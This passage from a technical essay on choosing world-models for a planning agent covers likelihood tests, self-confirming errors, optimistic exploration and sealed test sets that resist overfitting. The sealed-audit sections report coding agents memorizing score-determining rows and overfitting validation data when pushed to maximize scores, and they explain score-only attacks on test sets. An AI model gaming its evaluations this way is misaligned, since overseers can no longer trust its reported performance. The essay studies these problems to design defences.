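Σ *q*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) = Σ *p*ᵢ = 1.

On B, for example, a punctual trip multiplies Optimist's ratio by 0.995/0.80 and a late one multiplies it by 0.005/0.20. Weighted by the true probabilities of the two outcomes, these factors add up to 0.995 + 0.005 = 1. The two models agree on A, so the factor there is always 1.

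A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a martingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, its probability of ever reaching *c* is at most 1/*c*. So the probability that Optimist's likelihood ever reaches 20 times True's is at most 1/20, however long the firm keeps its log. The actual probability is about 4.7%, mostly from the case where the first fourteen trips on B are all punctual.

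Unlike the standard error of a held-out comparison, which applies to a test of fixed length, this guarantee holds even if the firm checks the ratio after every trip and stops when it likes, or if the planner chooses roads to make Optimist look good. But the firm can't select trips after seeing how they turned out, for instance by leaving late ones out of the log. The chances also add up across false models, so with ten of them, the probability that at least one ever leads True by a factor of 20 could be as high as one half.

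The bound requires True to be among the candidates. If both candidates are false, the choice of trips can decide which one scores better. For example, a model that gives B the correct 0.80 but gives A only 0.60 outscores Pessimist by 0.534 nats per trip on B, while Pessimist outscores it by 0.333 nats per trip on A. Pessimist therefore scores better in the long run if the van makes more than about 62% of its trips on A.

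The bound also doesn't rule out the tie that occurs when Pessimist keeps the van on A. All three models then average −0.199 per trip, and every likelihood ratio stays at exactly 1.

### Scoring each model on its own trips

A false model can even outscore the true one if the firm gives each model its own van and scores it only on that van's trips. This can easily happen when an agent develops several models in parallel, each with its own policy and log.

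| Model | Road its van takes | Log score on its own trips | Log score on all three vans' trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | B | −0.500 | −0.400 |
| Pessimist | A | −0.199 | −0.756 |
| Optimist | B | −1.064 | −0.775 |

When each model is scored on its own trips, Pessimist scores 0.301 nats per trip higher than True, and more data only make that ranking more certain. The log score is still strictly proper, but the models are now scored on different roads, and A is easier to predict than B. A model that led the planner to leave the van in the garage could get a perfect score of 0 by predicting with certainty that no parcel would arrive. If the firm made variants of its models and kept those that scored best on their own trips, it would tend to end up with models whose policies avoid anything hard to predict.

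The remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to pool the trips and score every model on all of them. This is always possible in principle, because a world-model gives probabilities for the outcomes of every action, including actions its own planner would not have taken.

The same problem arises when human forecasters choose their own questions. Someone who answers only questions as predictable as route A and always gives the correct 0.95 has an expected Brier score of 0.048, against True's 0.160 on B. Adding up log scores instead of averaging them makes the problem worse, because a log score for a yes-or-no event is never above zero, so a person who answers nothing gets the best possible total. A fair comparison uses only the questions both people answered, or enters a default forecast for each question a person skipped. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of question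 compared. Forecasters may well know most about the questions they choose, so their record on those is poor evidence about the rest.

### Closed-loop identification

In the 1970s, control theorists studied the problem of the untested road for an agent that refits its model by maximum likelihood at every step and then takes the action that is best under the fitted model. Mandl proved in 1974 that the estimates converge to the truth if any two candidate models make different predictions about every action in every state, as Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) recount in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. The models of the two routes fail this condition because they all make the same predictions about A.

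In 1979 Borkar and Varaiya worked out what happens without the condition. The estimates still converge, but the limiting model only has to be right about the actions that its own policy takes. If *p* is the true system, *θ* the limiting model and *π* the best policy according to *θ*, then

*θ*(*y* | *x*, *π*(*x*)) = *p*(*y* | *x*, *π*(*x*)) for every state *x* and next state *y*.

This is closed-loop identification. The agent learns how the world responds to its current policy but may remain wrong about everything else, as Pessimist remains wrong about B.

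Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that the surviving errors can make the limiting model *θ* understate the most the agent could earn, but never overstate it. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument in three steps. First, if *θ* were true, the most the agent could earn would be what *π* earns, because *π* is the best policy for *θ*. Second, *π* really does earn that amount, because *θ* correctly predicts what happens when the agent follows *π*. Third, what *π* really earns can't exceed what the best policy would earn.

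The figures for Pessimist are 0.95, 0.95 and 1.60. Optimist can't be a limiting model, because it predicts earnings of 1.99 on B, where the van earns 1.60. A surviving model can still overrate a road, as long as it rates that road below the one in use. If B pays 1.1, a model that gives B a chance of 0.85 values it at 0.935, which is too high but still below the 0.95 on A. The van stays on A, which is the better road at that price, so the error doesn't reduce its earnings.

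The planner tends to choose actions that the model overrates. This can lead to poor results for a while, but the resulting trips also expose the error. When the model underrates an action, the planner avoids it, so no trips expose that error.

### Wrong models that persist against every rival

Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies whether an agent can escape a worse model by keeping a better one in reserve. The agent uses one model and has one rival to compare it with. At each step it divides the rival's marginal likelihood on all the data so far by that of the current model, and it switches if the ratio exceeds a threshold above 1, say 20. It can switch back by the same rule. Between switches, it takes the actions that look best according to the current model. It may experiment to learn that model's parameters, but never to find out which model is better.

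Ba says that a model persists against a rival if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually settles on the model for good. A model is globally robust if, with a suitable prior over its parameters, it persists against every rival, including the true model.

Ba proves that a model is globally robust if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model has some chance of settling into. A self-confirming equilibrium is a strategy paired with a belief, where the strategy is optimal given the belief and the belief gives exactly the right distribution of outcomes for every action the strategy uses. The belief can be wrong about unused actions, as long as it doesn't make the agent want to use them.

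Pessimist passes this test, and Ville's inequality helps to explain why. As long as the van takes A, Pessimist's probabilities for what the firm observes are the true ones. So, as with True above, any given rival has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching the threshold against it. True never reaches the threshold, because its ratio to Pessimist stays at 1.

Optimist has no self-confirming equilibrium, since a firm using it sends the van along B, and Optimist is wrong about B. If True is the rival and the threshold is 20, the firm abandons Optimist within 22 trips with a probability of about 96%. The firm would also abandon Optimist if it considered only small changes. A rival a tenth of the way from Optimist to the truth, with 0.9755 in place of 0.995, would gain 0.302 nats on Optimist per trip. Ba proves more generally that a model that isn't globally robust will also fail against some rival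 that differs from it only slightly.

Raising the threshold doesn't increase the number of models that can be globally robust, but it does allow them looser priors. A model with adjustable parameters must give the parameter values that belong to these equilibria a prior probability of at least one divided by the threshold, which is 5% for a threshold of 20. If the probability were lower, a rival model could keep those values and drop nearly all the others, and its advantage would grow past 20 as the agent's belief narrowed to the same values. A simple false model with a firm prior can therefore be more robust than a correct model with a vague one.

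A self-confirming error need not involve an untried action. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), a later version of the same paper, gives the example of an artist who chooses an effort level *a* of 0, 1 or 2 at a cost of *a*(*a* + 0.5). Sales are (*a* + talent) × demand, plus noise. The artist's true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1, which earns 2.5 on average after costs.

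Suppose the artist is certain that their talent is 2 and learns about demand from sales. Sales are lower than the artist expects, so the artist concludes that demand is weak and makes less effort. Eventually effort falls to 0 and the artist's estimate of demand falls to 1. The artist then predicts sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, and actual sales average (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. The data do not contradict the artist's inflated view of their talent, even though the artist now earns 2 instead of 2.5.

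An artist who is certain that their talent is 0 instead alternates between two levels of effort. At an effort of 1, sales imply a demand of 4, which makes an effort of 2 look best. At an effort of 2, sales imply a demand of 3, which makes an effort of 1 look best. No single level of demand fits all the sales, and a correct rival model eventually wins. Even the overconfident artist, who overrates their talent but underestimates how much they could earn, fits Kumar and Becker's inequality.

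The March 2022 version of Ba's paper applies the theorem to an investor who chooses each period between a safe asset with a known return and several risky ones. Each risky asset's return depends on a market factor common to all the risky assets, a factor specific to that asset, and noise. At least one risky asset is in fact better than the safe one. The investor has a fixed and possibly mistaken view of the market factor, but learns about the individual assets.

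If the investor is so pessimistic that they think no risky asset could beat the safe one, they hold the safe asset for ever and see no returns that could change their mind, so this model is globally robust. An extremely optimistic investor keeps buying risky assets and gets lower returns than their model can explain, whatever they assume about each asset. A slightly less optimistic model then does better, so the extremely optimistic one is not globally robust. Milder errors in either direction are globally robust, because a wrong view of one asset can make up for a wrong view of the market.

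A globally robust model has a positive probability of persisting, but only for some priors, and that probability may be small. The theorem also assumes one rival at a time. Ba shows that with enough rivals even the true model can fail. Suppose the threshold is 20, an action has 22 equally likely outcomes, and the true model competes with 22 rivals, each almost certain of a different outcome. Whichever outcome occurs first, one rival will have given it nearly 21 times the probability that the true model did, so the agent switches to that rival. If the agent then chooses an action on which all the models agree, no further evidence can correct the mistake. Setting the threshold above the number of rivals restores the original theorem.

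### When no candidate fits the agent's own data

The false models that persist in Ba's main theorem correctly predict the outcomes of the actions the agent takes. Many models are too simple to do this for any action. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, prove that if the behaviour of an agent with such a model converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. For a single agent, this is a strategy and a belief, where the strategy is optimal given the belief and the belief is restricted to the parameter values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The divergence is averaged over actions, weighted by how often the strategy takes each one. A self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the model fits the outcomes of those actions perfectly.

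Their examples include a company that fits a straight line to a demand curve that may not be straight. The best line depends on the prices the company has charged, and the company uses that line to choose its next price. The two routes give a simpler case. Suppose a model uses a single probability of punctuality for both routes, and B pays 1.1. The planner prefers B whatever that probability is, because 1.1 times any probability is more than the probability itself. The estimate settles at 0.80, and the planner earns the 0.88 it predicts but misses the 0.95 available on A.

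If the firm now sends one van in twenty along A as an experiment, the best fit rises to 0.8075, but the planner still prefers B. No amount of experimenting would change that choice, because the model cannot represent a difference between the roads. The experiments would help only if the firm also had a model with a separate number for each road to compare it with. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that an agent with a misspecified model can hold beliefs that stay wrong and depend on its actions, even if it never stops experimenting.

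An agent might protect itself by acting cautiously whenever it suspects that the true model is missing. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent that becomes less concerned about this when a model fits past observations well. That is reasonable in many settings, but it wouldn't help a firm that relies on Pessimist, because Pessimist fits every trip on A as well as the true model does.

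### Random trials and mixed data

The most direct remedy is to send some vans along B whatever the model predicts. If 5% of trips go to B at random, True gains on Pessimist by 0.05 × 0.534 = 0.0267 nats per trip on average. The expected lead reaches 20 to 1 after about 112 trips, including five or six on B. (The lead moves in jumps and usually overshoots, so the average wait until it first passes 20 to 1 is a little longer, about 137 trips.)

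Even if Pessimist were right and B earned 0.60 instead of 0.95, the firm would lose only 0.35 on each trial, an average of less than 0.02 per trip. The trials also limit how badly the log can under-represent a road, because they don't depend on the model. A policy that always takes B now visits it at most about 20 times as often as the log does, compared with 1,000 times in the earlier example.

Random trials work less well when a discovery requires a long series of unusual actions. If each step is an experiment with probability 0.05, an agent will almost never make ten particular deviations in a row. Trials are also unacceptable if a single bad outcome would be very serious, as with the parcel of medicine. Unless someone else sets the schedule, as in a sealed audit, the agent could choose to experiment on days when it would learn little.

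In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) have the agent collect about half its new data in each round from a fixed exploration distribution and half by following its current policy. The agent then refits the model to all the data collected so far and plans again. The exploration data correct the model where it underrates actions, and the data from the agent's own trips correct it where it overrates plans. If a tenth of the exploratory trips use B while the current policy always takes A, B makes up 5% of the new data, the same share as with the random trials above.

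The method doesn't require the true model to be among the candidates. Its guarantee depends on finding a model that predicts the combined data well, and on the exploration distribution covering the situations that a good policy would visit. Someone therefore needs a rough idea of those situations before the agent has found a good policy. For the delivery firm, a log from an experienced human dispatcher might be enough.

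### Using optimism to choose experiments

Random trials spend as much effort on hopeless options as on promising ones. Kumar and Becker's alternative was to correct the bias they had found by leaning the other way. Their reward-biased likelihood picks the model that maximizes

log-likelihood + *α*(*t*) × best earnings according to the model,

where *t* is the number of steps so far. The weight *α*(*t*) must grow without limit, so that the agent keeps returning to promising possibilities, but more slowly than *t*, so that the data eventually outweigh it. Under these conditions the limiting model still fits the agent's own data, so its best earnings can't be higher than the truth. The bias ensures that they aren't lower either. The two must be equal, and the policy is therefore optimal.

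Suppose the van has only ever taken A and the weight is 10. The models tie on likelihood, so the added term puts Optimist ahead of True by 10 × (1.99 − 1.60) = 3.9. The van therefore switches to B, where True gains on Optimist by an average of 0.563 nats per trip. After about seven trips True scores higher, and the planner stays on B because B is also the better choice under True.

The method needs few trials when the promising road turns out to be worse. Suppose B yields 1.1 and the weight is ten times the logarithm of *t*. The firm then needs only about 24 trips on B to keep Optimist behind True over the first 10,000 trips, whereas random trials at a rate of 5% would use 500.

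Mete, Singh and colleagues prove that with a logarithmic weight, the total reward lost through learning grows only with the logarithm of time. Their method also did better than two standard algorithms in their simulations. But the proof requires a large enough weight, and how large depends on the smallest non-zero transition probability and the gap between the best and second-best policies. An agent still learning which policy is best is unlikely to know that gap. Hung and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a setting with many related options, where the loss grows roughly with the square root of time. Their guarantee holds even if the likelihood uses the wrong shape for the noise distribution.

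A related method keeps every model that the data haven't yet ruled out and acts on the most promising one. In the two-route example, the firm would keep each model whose likelihood is within a factor of 20 of the best. All three models meet this condition at first, so the planner uses Optimist and takes B. Once the data rule out Optimist, True is the most promising model left. By Ville's inequality, the probability that either false model ever eliminates True is at most 1/10. Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022) prove in *Optimistic MLE* that combining optimism with maximum likelihood finds near-optimal policies for a wide class of problems, including many in which the agent sees only part of the state. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

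### Does this let reward back into model selection?

Both methods favour models that predict high earnings. Although this looks like what accuracy-preserving selection was meant to exclude, the methods use the predicted earnings mainly to decide where the van goes next. A model that predicts high earnings is therefore tested early, and if the prediction is false, the test counts against the model.

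Reward affects only which surviving model the planner uses. Likelihood alone determines which models stay in the set, and the planner still chooses each road before seeing the outcome, so the martingale guarantee holds. But the planner deliberately uses the surviving model that predicts the highest reward, so the firm shouldn't treat that model as its best estimate. To tell a customer when a parcel will arrive, the firm should use the model with the highest likelihood.

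Reward-biased likelihood can select a less accurate model over short periods, because its score includes a bonus for predicted earnings. In the example, it ranks Optimist above True for the first few trips, even though True predicts better. The bonus per trip approaches zero as the log grows. The firm can avoid the short-term problem by using the biased score to choose roads and the plain likelihood to make predictions.

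Neither method aims to make the model accurate everywhere. If B pays only 0.9, it is worth less than A even under Optimist, so the van never takes B and the models stay tied. Not knowing more about B is harmless at that price, but if the payment rises to 2, the firm will have to start testing B from scratch. Liu and colleagues also give a version that explores without using reward and learns a model good enough to compute near-optimal policies for all reward functions at once. That suits a firm whose prices will change, but its van may have to make trips on roads that never turn out to matter.

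Optimism can also be dangerous. If nobody has tried an action and some surviving model predicts a high reward for it, the agent will try it, and the only evidence against the action may be the accident that follows. If the models are also trained to influence which action the agent takes, their predictions may be strategic.

### Optimistic world models in practice

Until recently, researchers had mostly applied reward-biased likelihood to small problems. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) adapt it to neural networks. They start with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world-model from real experience and trains its policy on trajectories the model generates. They add one term to the model's training loss that makes transitions leading to better-than-expected rewards more probable in those trajectories, and another that keeps the model's predictions from becoming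 too certain.

The optimistic version of DreamerV3 was tested on Atari100K, a set of 26 video games in which the agent gets the equivalent of about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. Averaged over ten runs per game, the optimistic version scored 152.68% and the original 97.45%. The same change raised the score of another agent, STORM, from 75.90% to 80.68%. Training the optimistic DreamerV3 on one game took 138 minutes, compared with 115 for the original.

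Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points in the gain for DreamerV3. In Krull, the optimistic agent had a higher mean score, 16,816 against 8,320, but a lower median, 7,215 against 8,955, so a few exceptional runs must have produced the higher mean. The result in Up N Down is more reliable because the median also rose, from 14,185 to 51,325. Across all 26 games, the optimistic agent had the higher mean in 14 and the lower in 11, and both agents scored zero in Freeway.

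Games with rare rewards are a better test of exploration. In Private Eye, the mean score rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median stayed at 100. With much longer training, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as the original in that game. In Montezuma's Revenge, known for being hard to explore, it reached the same score as the original with less experience. It also did better on two simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. The evidence supports a benefit in some games where exploration is difficult, but not a general 50% improvement.

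Mete and colleagues' experiments also depart from the theory by keeping the per-step weight on optimism constant at 0.0001, while the theory requires it to shrink towards zero. A constant weight biases the model permanently. On route B, with a payment of 2 and unlimited data, a per-trip weight of 0.0001 would move the fitted probability from 0.80 to about 0.80003, and a weight of 0.1 would move it to about 0.83. The scales in a neural network are different, but the agent performed poorly in a control task when they raised the weight to 0.1. The main results are game scores and rewards, which don't measure how much the added loss reduces predictive accuracy. An agent that needs reliable predictions could train a second model on the same data without the optimistic term, and use the optimistic model only to decide what to try.

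## Building a test set that the agent cannot choose or overfit

Random trials give the firm data on both roads. But an agent that chooses the days of the trials, or that sees its scores and adjusts to them, can still look better than it is. The remedy is a sealed audit, a test set that somebody fixes independently of the agent and that the agent can neither select, alter nor inspect. The delivery firm could build one like this:

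1. Someone outside the team that trains the agent decides in advance what the test should represent. Here that is the firm's working days over the coming months, with half the trips on each road.
2. A random draw picks the test days. On each of them, every model's forecasts for both roads go on record, and then a coin decides which road the van takes.
3. The results go into a file that neither the agent nor its training code can open.
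4. The firm scores every candidate on every trip in the file, including candidates whose planner would have taken the other road.
5. The firm tells the agent as little as possible about the scores.

The coin makes the trips on B a fair sample of all days. Without it, the choice of road can depend on the day. In the earlier example, B is on time on 90% of weekdays and 55% of weekend days. If a dispatcher used B only on weekdays, a model that gave B a 0.90 chance of being on time every day would score better than True. However, the coin also sends half of the audited vans down the worse road. A planner that already uses True loses 0.325 per audited trip on average, or about 166 over 512 trips.

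Keeping the results from an agent that can run code takes some care. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a coding agent that searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The researchers assembled the final test data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the search had ended. Where the data already exist, the agent could download them, so the researchers suggest cutting off its internet access or restricting its file permissions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents worked in the same improvement loop, and one of them memorized the rows that determined its score. It stopped doing so when the instructions disclosed that there was also a held-out split.

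### Credits that add up to real improvement

An agent that keeps refitting its world-model may submit hundreds of versions to the audit, and the firm may want to reward each improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber has developed this idea since 1991 under the name of compression progress. A model that gives the data a higher probability can also encode them in fewer bits, so better prediction is also better compression. The usual worry about such a reward is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimizes it. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, work out when the reward is safe from this problem.

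Let *L*(*θ*) be the expected loss of model *θ* on the audit, where the loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. At each step the agent receives the signed fall in loss, *L*(*θ*ₜ₋₁) − *L*(*θ*ₜ), which is negative if the model got worse. Over *T* steps, every loss except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the credits telescope:

Σ [*L*(*θ*ₜ₋₁) − *L*(*θ*ₜ)] = *L*(*θ*₀) − *L*(*θ*_T).

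On the coin-toss audit, the expected loss is 0.62 for Pessimist and 0.35 for True. An agent that moves from Pessimist to True gains 0.27, and loses it if it returns to Pessimist. Its total never exceeds 0.27, however often it switches between the two.

In practice the firm knows only the average loss on *n* test cases. Suppose this average is within Δ of the expected loss for every model the agent could reach. The credits still telescope, so their total is the starting average minus the final average. The starting average can be too high by Δ and the final one too low by Δ, so the total credit exceeds the real improvement by at most 2Δ, regardless of the number of steps.

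For *N* possible models and losses between 0 and *R*, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

Δ ≤ *R* √(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*n*)).

With 1,000 models, 512 test cases, a loss cap of 4.6 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 10.6, the square root is 0.102, and Δ is 0.47. The credits could therefore overstate the improvement by 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 nats, more than three times the difference between Pessimist and True. With 100 times the data, the figure falls to 0.094, which is enough to certify that improvement but too loose for small ones. If the firm had fixed only those two models in advance, 512 trips would have been plenty, since the standard error of their difference is about 0.03. The bound is looser because it covers all 1,000 models and uses only the range of the losses.

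The bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand models to a million raises it only from 0.94 to 1.20. But a flexible model with 1,000 adjustable eight-bit numbers has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ versions, and the firm would need about 270,000 cases to bring the bound back to 0.94. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the bound is useless for a neural network large enough to memorize the test set.

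Mittal and Gupta cap the log score by treating any probability below 0.01 as 0.01, which makes the score improper for rare events. If an accident has a true probability of 1%, a model that calls it impossible has an expected loss of 0.046, lower than the 0.056 of a model that gives the correct 1%. The firm can avoid this by admitting only models that keep their probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, or by using the Brier score, which is bounded without a cap. With a thousand models, certifying an improvement from Pessimist to True also takes fewer cases under the Brier score, about 1,400 compared with about 6,300 under the capped log score.

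### What happens when an assumption fails

Mittal and Gupta tested the assumptions on small puzzles in which a model predicts how a pattern of cells on a grid will change. They ran most of the experiments 20 times.

Progress measured on the agent's own data stream was between 29 and 30, while progress on the sealed audit was about 0.73, so the stream overstated the improvement by a factor of about 40. An agent that selects its data changes the test at every step, so there is no single loss whose values can cancel. With the most biased stream, the model became slightly worse on the audit.

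Another experiment moved a model back and forth between two states. Credits for all the steps, including those that made the model worse, summed to −0.07, the true change. Credits for the improvements alone summed to +1.42. If only improvements counted, an agent at the delivery firm could gain 0.27 in credit each time it forgot what it knew about B and relearned it.

Training directly on a test set of 24 cases made the model appear to improve by 2.39, but it got worse by 1.50 on new cases. The 2Δ bound still holds, but Δ is very large because the model can fit those 24 cases and predict badly everywhere else.

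In the last of these experiments, the agent made 8,000 queries to a test set of 200 cases. After each query it saw only its score, never the test cases. Its apparent progress exceeded its real progress by 3.24, above the threshold of 1.64 that the formula gives for 8,000 models fixed in advance. It passed this threshold in all 20 runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an agent that uses each score to design its next model could end up with any of far more than 8,000 models. The attack succeeded in every run with up to 800 test cases and in none with 3,200 or more.

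### Limiting what the scores reveal

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to overfit a test set using only the scores it returns. If the test is to predict 200 coin tosses, an analyst can submit 800 random lists of guesses, keep those that score above one half, and take a majority vote among them for each toss. The surviving lists are right on about 53% of those tosses on average, and the vote combines these small advantages into an accuracy of roughly 87%. On new tosses, the analyst will still be right half the time.

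An honest analyst can also overfit a holdout by reusing it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 10,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in the training data and the holdout, then built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on the same holdout, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

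Mittal and Gupta repeated their query attack under several rules for releasing scores. All four alternatives to exact scores kept the gap below 1.64.

| What the agent receives | Apparent minus real progress |
|---|---|
| Exact score after every query | 3.24 |
| Score on a freshly drawn subsample | 1.37 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 |
| Ladder | 0.00 |
| A single score | 0.00 |

If the agent sees only one score, it has no earlier scores to adapt to. Fresh subsamples add noise to every answer, so the agent needs more queries to learn the same amount, but a gap of 1.37 is still large. Rounding hides small changes in the score, but only if it is coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is too fine to stop Blum and Hardt's attack. They prove that it works whenever the released scores are within 1/√*n* of the exact ones, which is 0.016 for 4,000 cases.

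Their proposal, the Ladder, releases a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This limits overfitting because it allows few possible sequences of answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter version that returns only yes or no. With at most 50 queries, an agent can reach its seventh improvement through about 14 million sequences of answers. Its model depends on the test data only through those answers, so at most 14 million models are reachable at that point. The error bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only 16. With 5,000 cases, test accuracy is then within 4.7 percentage points of true accuracy, compared with 2.4 points for the first model.

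The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest users. Blum and Hardt applied a version whose margin is one standard error of the difference to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's. The Ladder also fits Mittal and Gupta's accounting, though it never deducts credit when the agent gets worse. Since it compares each model with the best one so far, the agent can't get credit for the same improvement twice. The credits add up to the improvement of the best model submitted, so the firm should use that model even if the agent has since switched to another.

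The guarantee assumes one history of answers. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. If copies of an agent can exchange results, the firm running them should therefore give them one shared ledger.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout suits a firm that wants an estimate for every model. If a model's average on the training data is close to its average on the holdout, the procedure returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of these noisy answers. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of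 that size. In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, the procedure prevented the overfitting.

This would be a poor choice for the delivery firm while most of its training trips are on A. Pessimist's loss is 0.20 on those trips and 0.62 on the audit. The procedure would treat that difference as overfitting, so even queries that involve no overfitting would soon use up the budget.

Telling developers only whether each model passed still increases the number of test cases needed. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculate how many cases are needed to test 32 successive models with 99.99% reliability. If developers learn immediately whether each model passed, estimating accuracy to within five percentage points takes 6,279 cases, and to within one point takes 156,955. If they learn nothing until the end, about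 63,000 cases are enough to estimate it to within one point.

### How often agents really overfit a test set

Mittal and Gupta's paper is a small-scale preprint. They checked the core of their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, but the experiments use artificial puzzles, and the successful attack involved a single cell of the grid. On their full-scale test sets, the same attack stayed below the threshold. Rewarding audit progress also helped only modestly. In a test where a quarter of the puzzle types were pure noise, an agent rewarded for audit progress spent 22% of its training on noise, compared with 50% for an agent rewarded for prediction errors. The first agent's final accuracy was 0.387, compared with 0.376 for an agent that chose puzzles at random.

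Bertran and colleagues independently tested the reuse problem on eight data sets, using research agents based on the language model Claude. Agents that saw exact scores for up to several hundred rounds did not noticeably overfit. Agents that received only yes-or-no answers did as well or slightly better on data they had never been scored on. But when agents could read the validation cases and were told to maximize the score at all costs, their score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better on the validation data than on untouched data.

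Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting. They had another agent summarize each strategy in at most 128 tokens (word fragments), then gave the summary to a fresh agent that couldn't see the validation data. The fresh agent could usually reproduce a real improvement from the summary, but not a memorized one. The check caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

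Studies of ordinary development are mostly reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) found no overfitting in about 60% of the searches for good training settings it examined. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose their settings on the test set. On one image task, nearly half the runs ended with the same settings that tuning on a separate validation set would have produced. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, choosing on the test set inflated scores by less than the ordinary variation between runs. The models' rankings barely changed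 as long as every model had the same advantage.

These studies concern people and programs choosing among a few sensible options, and these choices reveal little about individual test cases. An agent under strong pressure to raise its score may behave more like the attacker, and the firm can't easily tell in advance which kind of agent it has. Since yes-or-no answers did not hurt the performance of Bertran and colleagues' agents, there is a good case for using them from the start.

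### Choosing and renewing the test distribution

A seal protects a bad test as well as a good one. When all the candidates are false, the mix of roads can decide which one wins. The earlier model that was right about B but gave A only 0.60 beats Pessimist when the coin is fair, but loses if the coin sends 70% of the vans along A. Both audits would be sealed, so whoever sets the coin decides which false model the firm uses. Renggli and colleagues separate the team that supplies the test from the team that develops the models, which keeps the developers from setting the coin in their own favour. The supplying team still has to decide how much each road matters, because no theorem about scoring determines that.

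The audit may also fail to cover conditions the agent will meet later. Fregonara and colleagues describe how researchers built new test sets for two standard image collections, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, mainly because the distribution of images had shifted; overfitting contributed at most a little. If careful imitation produces a shift of that size, a firm whose vans start working in winter, or on a third road, should expect a larger one, which the 2Δ bound does not account for.

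Test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Renggli and colleagues' system counts how often developers have used a test set and alerts them when they reach the planned number of tests. The developers then receive the old set as validation data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets ready for this purpose. The system can't detect changes in the world, but Renggli and colleagues suggest detecting them by reversing the procedure and scoring one fixed model on a series of new test sets. If True's average loss on B climbed well above 0.50 over several sets, the firm would know that the road no longer behaved as it used to.

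Changing the test set also disrupts the accounting, because the credits telescope only while the loss is measured on the same set. If the firm replaced the coin-toss audit with one that used only A, Pessimist's loss would drop from 0.62 to 0.20 without any learning. The firm should therefore score the current model on the new set first and start a new ledger from that score.

Collecting a new test set is slow when every case is a real trip. At one audited trip a day, 512 cases take about 17 months and 51,200 take 140 years. Adding vans would help less than proportionally, since trips on the same day share weather and roadworks. A small firm has to choose between a large test set that partly describes last year's roads and a smaller, recent one that can detect only large differences between models.

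## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

A sealed audit stops the agent from choosing, altering or reading the test data. But if people read the agent's forecasts and act on them, the forecasts can still affect those data. Suppose the firm tells each customer on route B how likely the van is to be on time. Some customers then wait at the door, which saves the driver a few minutes. The delivery is on time with probability 0.72 if the customer is waiting and 0.42 if not. When the firm announces a chance *p*, a share *p* of the customers wait, so the actual chance is

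*f*(*p*) = 0.72*p* + 0.42(1 − *p*) = 0.42 + 0.3*p*.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of the outcome it is about, so that probability is no longer the constant 0.80 of the earlier examples. *Performative Prediction* (2020) set out the framework that most later work uses. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applies it to probability forecasts.

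A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, so *f*(*p*) = *p*. Route B's only fixed point is 0.42/0.7 = 0.60. If the firm announced the old figure of 0.80, the actual chance would be 0.66.

### Why the accurate forecast doesn't score best

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is still the squared error plus a term for how unpredictable the outcome is: (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The forecaster had no control over the second term in the earlier examples, but does here because *f* depends on the announcement.

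| Announced chance | Actual chance | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
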